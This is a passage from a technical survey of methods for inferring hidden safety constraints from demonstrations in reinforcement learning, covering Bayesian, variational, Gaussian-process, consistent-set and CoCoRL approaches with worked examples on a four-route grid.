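| {a, b} | 12.5% | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| {a, b, d} | 12.5% | 37.7% | 82.6% |

To find the chance that a particular cell is forbidden, we add up the probabilities of all the constraints that contain it.

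| Cell | Before | After 1 trip | After 5 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.85 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| d | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

After five trips, a and b are almost certainly forbidden, because an agent that could use those better routes would rarely pass them up five times in a row. The evidence about d builds up slowly. Once a and b are almost certainly forbidden, each further trip through c multiplies the odds that d is forbidden by only 1.37. At $\beta=3$ the factor is 1.05, and the probability that d is forbidden is 0.56 after five trips. For an optimal demonstrator, which would never use d anyway, that probability would stay at 0.50 however many trips the observer recorded.

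### Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning

Eight constraints are easy to list, but a nine-by-nine grid has $2^{81}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, or about $2.4\times10^{24}$. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a method for such problems called Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL). It applies to constraints an approach that researchers already used for rewards. In the version described in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the observer starts with a uniform prior over reward functions, treats each recorded action as a noisy choice of the best action, and samples reward functions from the posterior.

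A hypothesis in BICRL has two parts. One is a list that marks every state as forbidden or permitted, and the other is the size of the penalty for entering a forbidden state. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the likelihood as a product over the recorded steps:

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C,\lambda)\;\propto\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}e^{\,Q(s,a)-V(s)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty, and $Q$ and $V$ are the same kind of values as in the method of McPherson and colleagues for actions with uncertain results. The prior is uninformative, meaning that it is not supposed to favour any constraint.

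Because every step contributes its own factor, Papadimitriou and colleagues can learn from fragments of trajectories, and even from unconnected pairs of states and actions. On the four routes, a recording of the agent turning towards c at the junction is as informative as a recording of the whole trip, since after the turn there is only one way to go. A recording that starts after the turn shows that c is permitted but gives no information about a, b or d, because it is equally probable under every remaining hypothesis.

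The penalty lets the method handle demonstrators who make mistakes, such as the agent whose single accidental trip through a made {b, d} the best hard constraint. If entering a forbidden cell instead carries an extra penalty of 7, the agent under {a, b, d} goes through c on 99.1% of its trips and through a on 0.7%, so one trip in a hundred through a is unsurprising. Under {b, d} it would go through c on only 12% of its trips. The posterior therefore overwhelmingly favours {a, b, d} despite the mistake.

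The drawback of this tolerance is that "forbidden" becomes a matter of degree. If the penalty were only 0.1, closing d would hardly change the agent's behaviour, and we couldn't tell a closed d from an open one after any realistic number of trips. An 80% chance that d is forbidden therefore means little unless we also know how large the penalty is likely to be.

### Drawing constraints from the posterior

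BICRL avoids listing all the hypotheses by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the hypotheses and visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. In a simple version, the sampler holds one constraint at a time and repeats the following steps:

1. Propose a small change, such as opening or closing one cell.
2. Compute the posterior probability of the changed constraint relative to the current one. The sum over all hypotheses cancels out of this ratio.
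3. If the ratio is at least 1, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the constraint now held, whether or not it changed.

In the four-route example after one trip, a sampler at {a, b, d} usually accepts a proposal to open d, because the ratio is 0.73, and usually rejects a proposal to open a, because the ratio is 0.12. From {a, b}, it always accepts a proposal to close d. Over a long run, 56% of the recorded constraints contain d, so the estimated probability that d is forbidden is 56%.

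The number of samples limits how small a probability can be estimated. After five trips, the chance that a is open is about 1 in 22,000. A sampler that records 10,000 constraints after it has settled down will probably never visit one that leaves a open, so it will estimate the chance as zero. Estimating very small probabilities, which matter most when a violation would be disastrous, requires very long runs or another method.

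Each step can also be slow, because changing a constraint changes how the agent would behave, and the sampler must recompute that behaviour before it can compute the likelihood. Papadimitriou and colleagues offer a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines the results. Dividing a nine-by-nine grid into nine blocks of nine cells would leave only 512 possible constraint sets per block. However, an agent may take a detour in one block because of an obstacle in the next, and a purely local analysis could misread the detour.

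The survey by Liu and colleagues describes BICRL as working in several runs, each using the previous run's posterior as its prior. This is sound as long as each run uses new demonstrations. Using the same trip through c five times would raise the chance that d is forbidden from 0.56 to 0.83 without any new evidence.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and that the resulting policies are safer. Bayes' rule alone cannot explain these improvements, because under a uniform prior, two methods that use the same hypotheses and the same likelihood have the same best answer. Any advantage over the greedy method must come from the penalty, the ability to undo an early choice, or averaging over many constraints instead of committing to one.

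### Beta distributions for continuous problems

A sampler that marks each state as open or closed needs a finite list of states. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced sampling with variational inference, which searches a convenient family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Their method gives each state-action pair a permission score $\phi$ between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution, which is a flexible curve over that interval with two parameters, describes the uncertainty about the score, and a neural network computes the two parameters from the state and the action. Training maximises

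$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log P(\mathcal D\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi\mid\mathcal D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big),$$

where $p$ is the prior and $q$ is the approximate posterior. The first term is large when likely scores make the demonstrations probable, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

The method makes two approximations. It uses a Beta distribution for the posterior, though the true posterior need not have that shape, and it computes the distance from the prior separately for each state-action pair in the data, as though the scores were independent. They are actually dependent. After one trip on the four routes, the chance that a and b are both open is 6.7%, but multiplying their separate chances of being open gives only 4.0%. This is because if a is open, the trip through c was unlikely whether or not b is open, so it is weaker evidence against b.

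A permission score also differs from the probability that something is permitted. A Beta distribution with both parameters at 1 is flat with a mean of 0.5, which represents ignorance about the score. With both parameters at 50, the mean is still 0.5, but the score is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6, which represents confidence that the action is about half permitted. That would be an odd conclusion about a wall, which either blocks an action or doesn't.

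Liu and colleagues tested the variational method on five simulated robots with limits on their position and on two driving tasks built from recordings of German highways. In the driving tasks, the car had to stay below 40 m/s or keep at least 20 metres from other cars. Nobody knows what constraints real drivers obey, so the researchers imposed their own and trained artificial experts to respect them. Over 100 test runs per task, policies trained with the variational method broke the constraint less often than those trained with a maximum-likelihood network in six of the seven tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in five of those. For the "cheetah" robot, the violation rate was 0% with the variational method and 40% with the maximum-likelihood network. The exception was the ant robot, where the variational method had a rate of 2% and the maximum-likelihood network 0%.

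These are clear improvements, but the policies were often still unsafe. The swimming robot broke its constraint in 59% of runs and the pendulum in 39%. When Liu and colleagues deliberately included violations in the demonstrations, the maximum-likelihood network performed best. That makes sense if the Beta distributions capture uncertainty due to scarce data but not uncertainty about whether the demonstrator obeyed the rules.

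### Learning from ranked trajectories

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, kept the sampler but changed the evidence. A person sorts trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and some of the trajectories break the constraint. The method then asks how well a hypothesis explains the ranking. If $\bar R_i$ is the average reward per step of trajectory $i$, including any penalties, the probability that the person prefers $i$ to $j$ is

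$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}}.$$

Suppose someone ranks a trip through c above a trip through a, and treat each trip as a single step. At $\beta=1$ the probability of this ranking is 0.12 if a is open and 0.993 if entering a carries a penalty of 7, so this one comparison favours the penalty by about 8 to 1. Ranking c above d favours a penalty on d by only 1.37 to 1, because c is preferable to d even without a penalty. The calculation involves only the two trips, so the sampler does not need to compute how an agent would behave under the proposed constraint.

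A hypothesis marks each feature of the environment as a constraint or not and gives it a penalty. At each step, the sampler picks a feature at random and either flips its mark or adds Gaussian noise to its penalty. It accepts the change if the likelihood does not fall, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. This rule has no prior, so in effect it treats all hypotheses as equally probable before seeing the data. The method returns the most probable marks and penalties.

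A plain ranking shows which trajectory is better but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin from the preferred trajectory's score, so the penalties must be large enough to make up for it. They set the margins from the person's rough judgement of the gaps between groups. In one simulated task, a point had to reach a goal while avoiding two zones with true penalties of 10 and 100. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), the sampler identified the right two features as constraints even without margins. The estimated penalties moved closer to the true values when it was also told that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad.

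They also compared the method with one that learns soft constraints from demonstrations, on two robots with a limit on how far forward they could go. The sampler's mean squared error in the position of the limit was 0.07 for the cheetah and 0.2 for the ant, compared with 70 and 103 for the other method, which tended to put the limit close to where the robots started. The sampler took less than an hour for each robot, compared with about six hours. But the two methods were given different data. The sampler had 100 good trajectories and 100 labelled as bad, while the other method had 200 that were all treated as good, although some broke the constraint. Labelled violations are powerful evidence about where a boundary lies, and an observer who only watches a careful agent does not have them.

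This posterior is also probably far too narrow. Sorting 180 trajectories into three groups of 60 yields 10,800 pairs from different groups, and the likelihood counts each pair as separate evidence, although the person made far fewer independent judgements. This overcounting may do little harm to the most probable answer.

### Gaussian processes and the edge of the forbidden region

For constraints in continuous space, one can also model the boundary directly. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) describes the constraint by a function $g$ that is zero or negative where the robot may go and positive where it may not. It models $g$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution.

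The evidence comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which a locally optimal solution to a constrained problem has to meet. A driver looking for the shortest path goes straight unless something prevents it. If the path bends, and neither the car's limited steering nor any other known restriction explains the bend, then the car must be touching the edge of the forbidden region. The method proceeds in three stages:

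1. For each moment of each demonstration, check whether the known restrictions alone can explain the path. If they cannot, the unknown constraint is tight there, so $g=0$.
2. At each of these points, work out which way the boundary faces, and keep only the points where the answer is unique.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the zeros and directions, with an extra term that discourages it from classifying demonstrated positions as forbidden.

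The result is a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for $g$ at every point $x$, and hence a probability that the point is forbidden:

$$P(g(x)>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Even a place that the demonstrator visited has a small chance of being forbidden under this model, since a normal distribution never quite reaches zero. On the four routes, by contrast, a single trip makes it certain that c is permitted.

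Chou and colleagues measured the errors under two rules for calling a point safe. The first rule required the mean to be zero or below. The second required the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations to be zero or below, so that under the model a safe point had at most a 1% chance of being forbidden. The table gives the percentage of points that each rule misclassified.

| Task | Demonstrations | Wrongly called safe: mean only | With 2.33σ buffer | Wrongly called forbidden: mean only | With 2.33σ buffer |
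|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 4 | 0.004% | 0% | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Car on hills | 9 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 66% |
| Drone and two boxes | 24 | 3.2% | 0.14% | 1.6% | 87% |
| Drone and a tree | 25 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.7% | 38% |
| Robot arm | 50 | 1.4% | 0.003% | 0.7% | 73% |

The buffer nearly eliminates the dangerous errors, but for the car it needlessly rules out two thirds of the map. Most of that area is far from any demonstration, where the model has little data. Chou and colleagues consider this caution desirable in some cases because it keeps plans near the data, but they also list it as a limitation. Only a dense set of points on the boundary can reduce the uncertainty.

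The results depend heavily on the assumption that the true constraint is a typical draw from the Gaussian process. The process used favours smooth functions, so it fitted the sharp edges of the boxes poorly. It also left the boxes hollow, since no demonstration can go inside an obstacle. An earlier method learned the same obstacle without error when it was specified in advance that the obstacle consisted of two boxes. That method represented the tree poorly when it had to use six boxes, and wrongly classified 15% of points as safe. The Gaussian process method also relies on demonstrations being exactly locally optimal. If a driver swerved for no reason, it would infer a boundary where there is none.

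### When only the mean or the peak survives

Several of these methods compute a posterior but return only a single constraint. Papadimitriou and Brown return the posterior's peak. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes estimates for BICRL based on the peak and on the mean. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual practice as fitting a distribution from a manageable family and returning its mean. The paper's own method aims for a constraint that is strict enough at a chosen level of confidence.

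Reporting only the peak has the same weakness as the maximum-likelihood estimate. On the four routes, the peak is {a, b, d} after one trip and after five, although its probability rises from 38% to 83%.

The mean preserves more because it gives the separate chances for a, b and d, which show where the doubt lies. But it loses the dependence between cells, such as the extra chance that a and b are both open. In the variational method, it also loses the difference between a well-established score of 0.5 and a guess.

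It is not entirely clear what the variational method passes to the agent. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* cites it as an example of fitting a manageable family of distributions, and describes the mean as the output. But in their benchmark, Liu and colleagues attribute the method's low violation rates to making the agent satisfy all the constraints drawn from the distribution. If a cell is 10% likely to be forbidden, it is only a minor risk under the mean, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent draws will forbid it. Separate tests would be needed to tell whether the policies were safer because of the posterior itself or because the agent followed the strictest of several draws.

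### The method in 2025 and 2026

Posteriors over constraints have not become standard. Zhang and colleagues cite BICRL but do not adopt it, and Shah and colleagues compute a posterior over types of demonstrator rather than constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the field's aim as finding the smallest set of constraints that maximises the likelihood. Bayesian work on rewards continues, for example in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends posteriors over reward functions to higher-dimensional problems but does not infer constraints.

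*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) is an exception. It builds on the Gaussian-process method and uses the posterior to choose which demonstration to request next. While the earlier method used only the mean and covariance, this one draws several complete constraint functions from the posterior, each a possible version of the forbidden region, and searches for start and goal positions where a demonstration would reduce the uncertainty. It then adds the new demonstration to the data, refits the Gaussian process and repeats.

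In the four-route example, the observer can learn more by choosing the task. After five trips, almost every constraint drawn from the posterior forbids a and b, but about one in six permits d. Another ordinary trip through c would raise the probability that d is forbidden only from 0.83 to 0.87. The observer could instead request a trip while roadworks raise the cost of c to 6, which makes d the lower-cost route. If the agent still goes through c, the probability rises to 0.95, about the same as after four more ordinary trips. If the agent goes through d, then d is certainly permitted.

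## What is certainly allowed and certainly forbidden

The posterior for d depends on $\beta$ and the prior, both of which the observer has to choose. A third approach, which uses no probabilities over constraints, keeps every constraint that fits the demonstrations and reports only what holds under all of them.

### The consistent set and its three regions

The consistent set $\mathcal F$ contains every constraint in the hypothesis class that the demonstrations do not contradict, given the model of the demonstrator. Two regions follow from it by intersection:

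$$\text{certainly forbidden}=\bigcap_{C\in\mathcal F}C,\qquad \text{certainly allowed}=\bigcap_{C\in\mathcal F}\overline{C},$$

where $\overline{C}$ is everything that $C$ permits. The rest is the undetermined region, which some constraints in the set permit and others forbid. Control engineers use the same idea in set-membership estimation, where they assume only that measurement errors stay within known limits and keep every parameter value that fits the measurements. In machine learning, the set of hypotheses that fit the examples is called a version space.

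If the true constraint belongs to $\mathcal F$, it forbids whatever every member forbids and permits whatever every member permits, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The certainly allowed region is then an inner bound on the true feasible region, and everything outside the certainly forbidden region is an outer bound. As $\mathcal F$ shrinks, both certain regions grow or stay the same, because fewer constraints have to agree. More demonstrations shrink $\mathcal F$. A stricter model of the demonstrator or a narrower hypothesis class also shrinks it, but may do so by excluding the true constraint.

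If the demonstrator on the four routes is optimal, only the forbidden sets {a, b} and {a, b, d} fit its behaviour, so a and b are certainly forbidden, c is certainly allowed and d is undetermined. If the demonstrator's cost of 4 may be up to 1.5 times the lowest permitted cost, only routes costing less than 4/1.5, or about 2.67, must be forbidden. Route a costs 2, so it is still certainly forbidden, but route b costs 3 and is now undetermined, as d is.

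| Assumption about the demonstrator | Constraints that fit | Certainly forbidden | Undetermined | Certainly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 | a, b | d | c |
| Cost at most 1.5 times the optimum | 4 | a | b, d | c |
| Cost at most twice the optimum | 8 | none | a, b, d | c |
| Boltzmann | 8 | none | a, b, d | c |

The table omits the number of trips because it makes no difference. Under the Boltzmann model, a trip through c has positive probability under every hypothesis that permits c, so no number of such trips contradicts any of them. Proving that something is forbidden therefore requires a model in which some behaviour is impossible, and someone has to choose the limit. A limit of 1.5 would be a poor choice for a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta=1$. With nothing forbidden, such an agent takes c or d on 12% of its trips, and an observer who saw one of those trips first would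 wrongly conclude that a is certainly closed.

### Cheaper trajectories as evidence

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues, which treats every cheaper trajectory as a violation, works on a grid. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The method has four steps:

1. Sample trajectories that have the same start and goal as a demonstration, obey all the known restrictions and cost less.
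2. Require $\sum O(z)=0$ over the cells of each demonstration, so that all of them are permitted.
3. Require $\sum O(z)\ge 1$ over the cells of each cheaper trajectory, so that at least one of them is forbidden.
4. For each cell that no demonstration visits, add the condition $O(z)=0$ and check whether any assignment still meets all the requirements. If none does, the cell is certainly forbidden.

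The checks use an integer program, which searches for whole-number solutions to such conditions. The last step solves at most $G$ separate problems, which can run in parallel, instead of searching through all $2^G$ assignments of $G$ cells. For the four routes, the requirements are $O(c)=0$, $O(a)\ge1$ and $O(b)\ge1$. They cannot be met if $O(a)=0$ or $O(b)=0$, but d can take either value.

The sampling procedure, called hit-and-run, starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the demonstration's, and repeats. It will not find every lower-cost trajectory, but the guarantee still holds because missing one only leaves the consistent set larger than it needs to be.

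The inference in the example is unusually precise because each route crosses only one doubtful cell. If a trajectory through ten unvisited cells scores better on the objective than the demonstration, we learn only that at least one of the ten is forbidden, which rules out one in 1,024 possible assignments. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short piece of it. If only one point changes and the result scores better, the new point must be forbidden, which can rule out half of the assignments.

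Sometimes we can infer that at least one of several cells is forbidden, but not which. In the five-by-five grid, each of the three remaining constraints forbids at least one of the two disputed cells, but both cells belong to the undetermined region. A path that crossed both would certainly break the constraint without touching any certainly forbidden cell. Dividing the grid into three regions therefore loses information that the consistent set contains.

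### How much of an obstacle demonstrations can reveal

Even with unlimited demonstrations, this method can prove that a state is forbidden only if it lies in an outer shell of the forbidden region. To prove a state forbidden, the observer must know that every other state on some trajectory better than the demonstrated one is permitted. The forbidden state must therefore lie within one time step of a permitted state. Chou and colleagues prove that the shell is no thicker than the greatest distance the system can move in one step. If a robot moves at most ten centimetres per step, its demonstrations can reveal only the outer ten centimetres of a wall. In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary.

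Knowing the shell may be enough for planning, because a robot starting outside the wall has to land in the shell before it can get any deeper. But demonstrations are often not enough to identify the whole shell. If the demonstrator is minimizing path length, a straight stretch has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence that any ground is forbidden. In tests with a U-shaped obstacle, Chou and colleagues could not prove that the ground along its long straight edges was forbidden, since no shorter path enters that ground at only one point. The certainly forbidden region tended to be much smaller than the true one. Choosing the smoothest constraint in the consistent set reproduced the U exactly, but that choice is not guaranteed to be correct.

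When motion is continuous, the guarantee holds only under two conditions. No cell may contain both permitted and forbidden ground, and each lower-cost trajectory must have a sampled point in every cell it crosses. If the sampling skips the cell where the violation happened, the program can mark a safe cell as forbidden. In that case, Chou and colleagues can guarantee only that the learned forbidden region lies within the true one expanded on all sides by the distance the system could travel during the longest sampled trajectory. For a simulated car, those trajectories lasted up to 14.1 seconds, and the region marked as certainly forbidden did include a cluster of safe cells. They observed that the bound is very pessimistic in practice and that further demonstrations remove such errors, because the program stops marking a cell as forbidden once a later demonstration drives through it.

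The method can learn much more when the constraint depends on a single feature. In one test, a robot would slip on slopes steeper than 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided the range of slopes into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

### Shapes instead of cells

A grid becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows, and it can't be used to infer that an unvisited cell is permitted. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a shape $A(\theta)$ described by a few unknown numbers $\theta$, such as the sides of a box. The consistent set then contains every $\theta$ for which $A(\theta)$ includes no point of any demonstration and at least one point of every lower-cost trajectory.

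Knowing the shape of the forbidden region lets the observer draw conclusions about places that no trajectory reached. If the region is a single box with sides parallel to the axes, and two points are certainly forbidden, then everything in the smallest such box containing both is certainly forbidden too. The observer may therefore be able to establish that the interior of an obstacle is forbidden, which is never possible with the grid method.

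To classify a point, the program searches once for a consistent $\theta$ that forbids it and once for a consistent $\theta$ that permits it. The point is certainly allowed if the first search finds none, certainly forbidden if the second finds none, and undetermined if both find one. A continuous space has too many points to check individually, so another program starts from a point that is certainly allowed or certainly forbidden and finds how far one can move before some consistent $\theta$ would change the classification. This certifies a whole cube at a time.

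Chou and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm with seven joints that had to keep the position and tilt of its hand within a six-dimensional box. After seven optimal demonstrations, the certainly allowed region matched the true one, and the certainly forbidden region nearly did. For a simulated drone with a limit on how fast it could rotate, two demonstrations were enough. Everything the method labelled as certain was correct in both cases. A neural network trained on the same trajectories made mistakes, and its accuracy on the arm sometimes fell when demonstrations were added. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the network learning one constraint that roughly fits the demonstrations, whereas their method takes into account all the constraints that fit exactly.

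They also recorded five demonstrations from a person moving the arm in virtual reality, and treated a trajectory as forbidden only if its cost was below 90% of the demonstrated cost. For the first four demonstrations, the method ruled out too many angles, partly because nobody knew how far from optimal the person was. The fifth demonstration, which used the most extreme angles, removed most of the error.

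### Conditions for local optimality

Both methods require a demonstrator who is at least close to the best possible trajectory overall, and both require a known cost. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, relaxed both requirements by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the Gaussian-process method uses to find points on a boundary. Here they define the consistent set. For an unknown constraint $g(\xi,\theta)\le 0$, a value of $\theta$ is consistent with a demonstration $\xi$ if some multiplier $\lambda$ satisfies

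$$g(\xi,\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,g(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad \nabla \text{cost}(\xi)+\lambda\nabla g(\xi,\theta)+\dots=0,$$

where the dots stand for similar terms from the known restrictions. The last condition means that any small change that would lower the cost must run into a restriction. The third means that the unknown constraint can block a change only where the demonstration touches its boundary.

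A robot on a line must stop as close as possible to position 10 without passing an unknown wall at $\theta$. Its cost is $(x-10)^2$ and the constraint is $x-\theta\le0$. If it stops at 7, the last condition becomes $2(7-10)+\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=6$. The third becomes $6(7-\theta)=0$, so the wall is at 7. This one demonstration shows that positions up to 7 are certainly allowed and all others are certainly forbidden. If the robot had stopped at 10, $\lambda$ would be zero and the wall could be anywhere from 10 upwards. Positions up to 10 would then be certainly allowed, but those beyond 10 would be undetermined.

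The guarantee holds for the same reason as before. A locally optimal demonstration meets the conditions for the true $\theta$, so the true $\theta$ is always in the consistent set. This proof does not extend to demonstrations that are only roughly locally optimal. For those, Chou and colleagues minimise the amount by which the conditions fail, but warn that nobody knows in general how this amount relates to the demonstration's extra cost.

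From globally optimal demonstrations, an observer can identify every forbidden region that locally optimal ones would reveal, and sometimes others. In one of the paper's examples, two paths bend round a box. If the paths are the shortest possible, part of the box is certainly forbidden. If they are only locally shortest, an infinitely thin barrier would explain them equally well, so the certainly forbidden region has no area. In the four-route example, a driver who has perfected the trip through c without considering the alternatives is locally optimal, so an observer who assumes only local optimality could not conclude that a or b is closed.

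In practice, though, the KKT method can learn more than sampling, as it did on a simulated drone. Sampling finds only some of the trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstration, particularly for systems with complicated motion. The KKT method is not fast, however. For a robot bartender with 15 unknown constraint parameters, finding one consistent solution took 17 seconds on a laptop, and checking a single point took about 16 seconds.

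### When the cost is uncertain

The cost can also be an unknown in the KKT conditions. The program then searches for a constraint and a cost that together explain the demonstrations, and a point is certainly allowed or certainly forbidden only if it has that status under every such pair.

Suppose the observer of the robot on the line knows only that its target is between 5 and 12. The robot stops at 7. Its target may have been 9 and a wall stopped it, or its target may have been 7 and the wall is far away. Every wall position from 7 upwards is consistent with this behaviour, so the ground beyond 7 changes from certainly forbidden to undetermined. The ground up to 7 remains certainly allowed, because the robot could not have reached 7 if the wall were any closer.

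How much an observer can know for certain depends on which motives they consider possible. Chou and colleagues compared two families of cost functions on the same pair of demonstrations. One had only two unknown weights, but these could be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path instead of the shortest. That preference could explain a detour without any obstacle, so the certainly allowed and certainly forbidden regions were both empty. The other family had 20 unknown weights, all positive, so every cost function in it penalised movement. With this family, the method recovered the obstacle exactly.

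### Safe averages

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, go further and assume nothing about the demonstrators' goals. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), deals with soft constraints, which limit an expected total. It summarises each policy $\pi$ by its feature expectations $\mathbf f(\pi)$, the discounted totals of measured quantities such as speed or time spent close to another car. Each unknown constraint has the form

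$$\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)\le \epsilon_j,$$

with unknown weights $\phi_j$ and an unknown limit $\epsilon_j$.

A mixture of two safe policies is safe under such constraints, because its expected cost is an average of two costs that are both within the limit. The safe set therefore includes the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Lindner and colleagues declare exactly this hull safe. The guarantee requires that all the demonstrations were safe and that the constraints depend only on the chosen features. It holds even if the demonstrators had different goals and pursued them badly.

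In the soft version of the four routes, route a has a hazard of 1, route c has none, and the expected hazard must not exceed 0.5. If one driver always takes route c and another tosses a fair coin between the two, the hull contains every policy that takes route a on at most half its trips and route c on the rest. These are exactly the policies that the constraint allows among those using only these two routes.

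CoCoRL can also identify policies that are certainly unsafe if we further assume that the demonstrators are optimal for rewards that are linear in the features, and that each reward distinguishes between at least two of the demonstrations. In the example, the driver who tosses a coin must prefer the toss to always taking *c*, since both were permitted. This driver would do better still by taking *a* more than half the time, but stopped at half, so anything above half must be forbidden. Lindner and colleagues prove that neither the safe set nor this unsafe set can be made larger without additional assumptions.

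In the original example, where all $n$ trips go through c, the hull is a single point, so CoCoRL certifies only the policy of always taking c. Routes a, b and d are undetermined because the method does not use the fact that a and b cost less and has no second demonstration for comparison.

The guarantee also weakens when feature expectations are estimated from a limited number of recordings. A driver who tosses a coin and happens to take *a* on the only recorded trip looks like a driver who always takes *a*, and always taking *a* is unsafe. With enough recordings of each driver, Lindner and colleagues can guarantee with high probability that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a limit by more than a chosen margin, but halving the margin requires about four times as many recordings. A stricter option is to draw a confidence region around each estimate and keep only the points that lie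 in the hull for every possible position of the true values within those regions, though if the regions are large, there may be no such points.

### Whether CoCoRL can do anything new

Kim, Swamy and colleagues object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that CoCoRL makes the learner replay the experts' behaviour, so it might perform extremely badly on a new task. This is true of the four routes. If roadworks raise the cost of c to 600, CoCoRL will still go through c.

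CoCoRL's maximality result shows that a method that permits policies outside the hull must assume more than CoCoRL does. For any such policy, there are constraints and rewards under which all the demonstrations would be optimal and the policy would be unsafe. This happens, for example, if the hull is the true safe set and the demonstrators were indifferent among everything in it. Kim and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and that the true constraint belongs to a given class. These assumptions give them a statistical guarantee for new tasks: if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner has seen enough of them, it will do well on average over tasks. The guarantee does not certify any particular action.

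Experiments by Lindner and colleagues partly confirm the objection. They compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator that stores the demonstrated policies and picks the best one for each new task. In grid worlds where the dynamics stayed the same, the two performed identically, even when the goals moved. This must happen when rewards are linear in the features, because a linear reward always reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration.

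When Lindner and colleagues changed the dynamics by removing the random moves from the grid, some of the imitator's stored policies became unsafe, while CoCoRL found policies that kept to the learned limits. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then drove straight on safely. CoCoRL restricts averages of features, so it allows any behaviour with acceptable averages, even if nobody demonstrated it. Coarser features allow more undemonstrated behaviour, but they also make it riskier to assume that the constraint depends on those features alone.

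The hull can grow to include everything useful if the demonstrators' goals are varied enough. Lindner and colleagues give a bound on how many demonstrations are enough when the demonstrators are optimal and their linear rewards come from the same distribution as those of the new tasks. For a true safe set with ten corners, about 460 demonstrations give a 90% chance of doing as well as if the constraint were known.

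Kim and colleagues also criticise Chou's work for trying to recover the whole constraint, which they call "a red herring on realistic problems". They show that recovering a single linear constraint requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, each exactly at the constraint's limit and none a mixture of the others. A five-by-five grid with four moves per cell would require 100 such policies. The criticism seems fair about full recovery, but it applies less to bounds, which remain valid when recovery fails and show where it failed.

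### A set of solutions with nothing undetermined

Yue and colleagues also define their solution as a set, the feasible cost set. It contains the cost functions that make the expert's policy optimal while marking the fewest possible state-action pairs as violations. Under these functions, pairs that the expert uses have no excess cost. Unused pairs that would have earned more than the expert's policy must have a positive excess cost. The remaining unused pairs are "non-critical", and their excess cost is zero or less.

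This looks like the three regions but means something different. On the four routes with a hard constraint, every cost function in the set assigns a positive cost to a and b and zero cost to c and d, so the functions differ only in the size of the costs on a and b. Intersecting over them would put d in the certainly allowed region even though no demonstration has used d, because the requirement of fewest violations has already removed {a, b, d}.

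The accuracy guarantee is that, with high probability, every cost function in the true feasible set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa. It covers errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy, but not prohibitions that never affected the expert. For this reason, the learned constraints never fully matched the real ones in two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues tested.

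### How the bounds fail

Every guarantee in this section requires the true constraint to be in the consistent set. If a false assumption excludes that constraint, the regions labelled certainly allowed or certainly forbidden can be wrong.

A single demonstration that breaks the constraint is enough to make the observer's answer wrong. Suppose a, b and d are all closed and the observer allows costs of up to 1.5 times the optimum. The driver goes through c many times and once, by mistake, through d at a cost of 5. The observer concludes that d is open and that anything with a cost below 5/1.5, or 3.33, must be closed, so b moves from undetermined to certainly forbidden. The only constraint that still fits is {a, b}, which wrongly leaves d open. More trips through c cannot correct the error, because they all fit {a, b}.

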